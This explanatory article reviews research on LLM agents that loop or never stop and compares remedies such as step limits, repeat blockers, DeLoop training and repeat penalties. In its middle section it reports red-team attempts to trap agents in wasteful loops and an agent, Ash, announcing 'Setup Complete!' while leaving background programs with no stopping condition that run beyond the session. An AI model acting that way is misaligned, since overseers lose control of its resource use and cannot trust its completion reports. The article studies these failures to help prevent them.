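The two studies are consistent, partly because they measure looping differently. A run with one repeated call among 20 counts as looping in CodeGym, but its loop ratio would be at most 5%. The Gemini test was also unusually severe because the software summarised the history after only 1,400 tokens, far less than these models can hold. Each figure comes from one set of runs, and comparable measurements for the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models seem to be lacking.

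Agents fail more often in runs where they loop. With summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its looping runs and 12% of the others. Hard tasks may explain some of the gap, since they are likely to cause both more loops and more failures. To find out how much harm the loops do, researchers have to remove them and see whether the agent succeeds more often.

### When worse information helps

One way to disturb a loop is to give the agent false information. Zenkri and Brock (2026) did this in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, using a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts. Whether a part can move depends on the positions of the others, and the agent has to discover these dependencies by trial and error. To solve the puzzle, it must move one particular part within 20 steps.

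OpenAI's model o1 first controlled a robot arm. It solved the puzzle in 8 of 10 trials whether it saw ordinary images, images with depth, or an exact description of each part's position. It reached that rate by step 11 with ordinary images and by step 15 with the exact description, even though it misread the result of its action about 22% of the time with ordinary images and only 5% with the description.

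To test whether the errors were helping, Zenkri and Brock ran a simulation with another OpenAI model, GPT-4o. They gave it exact descriptions but reversed the reported result of each action with a fixed probability. Without reversals, GPT-4o solved 23.3% of the puzzles. Its success rate peaked at 2.85 times that level when the reversal probability was 40%, and fell at higher probabilities. Loops, which they defined as sequences of at least three actions that appeared at least twice in a trial, were also least common at about 40%.

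A likely explanation is that a failed action leaves the puzzle unchanged, so an accurate report gives the model the same situation again and it responds the same way, whereas a false report changes the text it sees. But the link with loops is only a correlation, because the researchers varied the noise and not the loops. The simulation and the robot also used different models, both now old. A simple strategy based on how people solve such puzzles succeeded every time with exact information, so the accurate reports were not the underlying problem. Adding false reports would also be dangerous for an agent that needs to know whether a valve is open.

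### Conversations and programs that don't end

The evidence for endless conversations between agents is weaker than it first appears. In a case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers tried to draw agents into loops that would waste computing resources. Two agents replied to each other for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, but it later turned out that a user had stepped in every few messages and made them write more, so the exchange didn't keep itself going. It also used few tokens for its length, about as many as Qwen3-8B used on two or three CodeGym tasks with summaries, which averaged about 24,000 tokens each.

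The other attempts had a more worrying result. An agent called Ash set up two background programs, one to monitor something and one to update it, rather than looping itself. It announced "Setup Complete!", but neither program had any condition for stopping. In another attempt, a request to relay messages led to a scheduled job with no end date. Monitoring only the agent's own messages would not catch these programs, because they can keep running after the agent has finished.

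Agents can also get stuck because developers write code that repeats steps with no effective limit. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built a tool that searches an agent's source code for this problem. In 6,549 public projects, the tool reported 74 possible cases. The researchers checked each by hand and confirmed 68, spread across 47 projects. The most common were retries without a limit (17 cases), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between several agents with no maximum number of turns (14).

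One program asks a language model for a plan and tries to convert the reply into a fixed format. If the conversion fails, the program discards the error and asks again, with no limit on attempts. An assistant built from an NVIDIA template responds to an empty answer by adding "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and trying again. Each of these retries makes the conversation longer, so it takes more computation to process.

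The affected projects are only 0.7% of the total, but the tool missed some. The researchers confirmed seven more cases when they checked reports from two other methods. The tool also reads only Python code, and it looks for places where an endless loop is possible, so it doesn't measure how often one happens in use.

Most agent frameworks already offer limits, but a limit has to cover the whole loop, including any restarts. If an agent may take at most 10 turns, but a second program restarts it whenever the result is unsatisfactory, the total number of turns is still unlimited. Allowing at most five restarts would cap the total at 60 turns, with 10 for the first attempt and 10 for each restart.

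### Agents with no task

An agent with no task might stop, or fall into a loop sooner than one with a goal. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, with instructions that included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each run lasted ten cycles. At the end of a cycle, the model wrote a note to itself, and the software immediately restarted it with that note and its earlier messages. The model could also store memories and message a human operator, but it couldn't run code or act on the outside world.

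None of the models stayed idle. Szeider sorted the runs by what they mainly did:

| Model | Built projects | Experimented on itself | Philosophised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one run, o3 first reviewed what it knew about how ants find food. It then designed a search method in which simulated ants also leave a warning scent, wrote a program to test the idea, and found four bugs by working through the code without running it. Gemini 2.5 Pro incorrectly predicted its own first action in the next cycle. Claude Opus 4.1 started with the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced, and ended by discussing how a limited life might give things meaning.

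The agents didn't ask for more abilities or try to keep running after their sessions ended. This is mildly reassuring about power-seeking, but they had few ways to gain power and no task that power would have helped with.

The differences between models are striking, but three runs per model is a small sample. Szeider also set the temperature at 0.2 or lower, which may have made runs of the same model more alike. The prompt described each agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and included an instruction to choose what to explore, so a model that built a project or studied itself was roughly following instructions.

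The software also warned an agent if its notes became too similar from one cycle to the next. The warning rarely appeared, which suggests that these agents didn't repeat themselves much. But they ran for only ten cycles, and an agent that runs for months has more time to exhaust its ideas or lose its history. Szeider thinks the patterns probably come from the models' training. If so, an agent that finishes its task and gets no further instructions will fall back on habits from its training, and those habits will depend on which model the designer chose.

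### Is the objective at fault?

An empowerment-seeking agent that plays with a useless dial forever is doing what its objective rewards, and so is a curious agent that watches a noisy television. Better objectives would change what both agents do. The server-counting agent, by contrast, gains nothing from repeating a search and uses up one of the 30 rounds it has for the task, so its objective already discourages looping.

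The memory experiments separate the two explanations most clearly. Chen and colleagues kept the model and tasks the same and changed only how much history the model could see, and the share of runs with loops roughly doubled. The objective hadn't changed, so it can't explain the increase. An agent told to keep its options open would also repeat itself if it forgot which options it had tried.

Objectives do matter when a task has no stated end. Ash's monitoring program ran indefinitely partly because "monitor this" has no natural end. An objective with a time limit, or a penalty for using resources, would have given the agent a reason to include a stopping condition.

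Stopping an agent from looping also doesn't improve its goals, and an agent with a bad goal may do more harm once it stops wasting steps. The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept going for days, but they shared discoveries and tried new approaches, so a search for repeated actions might not have found much wrong.

### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is a limit on steps, time or cost, enforced by the surrounding program. Hou and colleagues recommend limits on every retry and on the length of the stored conversation, because a developer can't rely on the model to stop by itself. A sensible limit rarely stops an agent that would have succeeded with more attempts. If each attempt to produce a usable plan has an 80% chance of working, independently of the others, five attempts will all fail about once in 3,000 times. If the attempts keep failing for the same reason, more attempts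 wouldn't help. A limit stops the waste but leaves the task unfinished.

A program can also watch for repeated actions and step in. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, flags an agent as stuck when the same action gives the same result four times. A stricter version refuses any repeated call and returns the earlier result with a warning. Chen and colleagues compared this blocker with DeLoop, their own training method, on Qwen3-8B with summaries:

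| Remedy | Tasks where the model proposed a call it had already made | Steps per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | 15.00 | 25.1% |
| Blocker | 71.3% | 14.71 | 25.3% |
| DeLoop training | 13.6% | 4.67 | 25.9% |
| Both | 13.7% | 4.84 | 27.7% |

The first column counts every repeated proposal, including calls that would have returned something new, so its figures are higher than the share of runs with loops. The blocker stopped the repeated calls from running, but the model kept proposing them. The model still had to write out each refused call, so the blocker saved no computing.

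Any detector also has to distinguish a loop from reasonable repetition, such as an agent checking more than once for a file it is waiting for. Chen and colleagues considered a broader rule that would also catch calls with slightly different details. But with the full history, these near-repeats were more common in tasks that the model solved, so a rule against them might block useful work.

DeLoop gets its training examples from the agent's own loops. It pairs each repeated call with the first later action that was different and didn't loop. In the server example, the repeated search is the bad action and marking the server is the good one. Nobody has to supply correct answers. The model then trains to minimise

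−log σ(β[log(π(good)/π₀(good)) − log(π(bad)/π₀(bad))]),

where π is the probability the model now gives to an action, π₀ is the probability it gave before training, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the good action gains probability relative to the bad one. In practice, training mostly made the bad action much less likely and did not make the good one more likely.

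After training, the share of Qwen3-8B's runs with loops fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the model solved hardly any more tasks, so its looping was more a symptom of its inability to make progress than the cause of its failures. Training helped larger models more, raising the share of tasks solved from 45.1% to 52.3% for Qwen3-14B and from 37.7% to 44.8% for Qwen3-32B. These gains recovered most of the performance the two models had lost when the software began summarising their history.

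A low loop rate can also be misleading, because an agent that does less has fewer chances to repeat itself. Suppose each working action after a summary has a probability of at least δ of being a repeat. Chen and colleagues prove that a model averaging at most ε repeats per task can then average at most ε/δ such actions per task. If δ is ¼ and ε is ½, the limit is only two actions. To do more work without looping more, the model has to get better at recognising what it has already done.

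After training, Qwen3-8B seems both to finish more often when it would have looped and to loop less overall at comparable stages of a task. At points where the original model had looped, the trained model chose to finish and give an answer 24.0% of the time, compared with 3.6% before training. Between steps 10 and 14, the share of steps that were loops fell from 32.8% to 7.0%. The results were weaker in ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, for a version with extra training data from other environments. Loops fell from 96.5% to 83.5% of runs, but success also fell, from 3.5% to 1.5%.

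Another approach changes the reward during training. Dupty and colleagues subtract a small penalty whenever the agent gets an observation it has already had in the same attempt. Without discounting, the total penalty is

γ × (number of observations − number of different observations),

where γ here is the size of the penalty and not the discount factor. They set it at 1/40 of the reward for success, so 20 repeated observations cost half as much as success earns. The task was already worth finishing quickly, but the penalty tells the model which steps were wasted, where a single reward at the end does not.

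Two copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, were trained in ALFWorld with identical settings except for the penalty. After 100 training steps, 59.3% of observations were repeats without the penalty and 37.0% with it. The agent with the penalty also found the object it needed in 87.5% of attempts, compared with 76.6% for the other agent. With longer training, repeated steps fell to 11.5%, compared with 45.3% for an agent trained with GiGPO, an established method. In WebShop, the same comparison showed only a small drop, from 43.3% to 40.8%.

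This penalty avoids one problem with curiosity rewards, since an agent earns nothing extra by watching random pictures. It works best when the same situation always produces the same text, as in ALFWorld. If observations included the time of day, they would never repeat exactly, and the agent could loop without any penalty. The penalty is also wrong for jobs such as watching a smoke detector, where the agent should get the same reading thousands of times, because it would give the agent a reason to look at something else.
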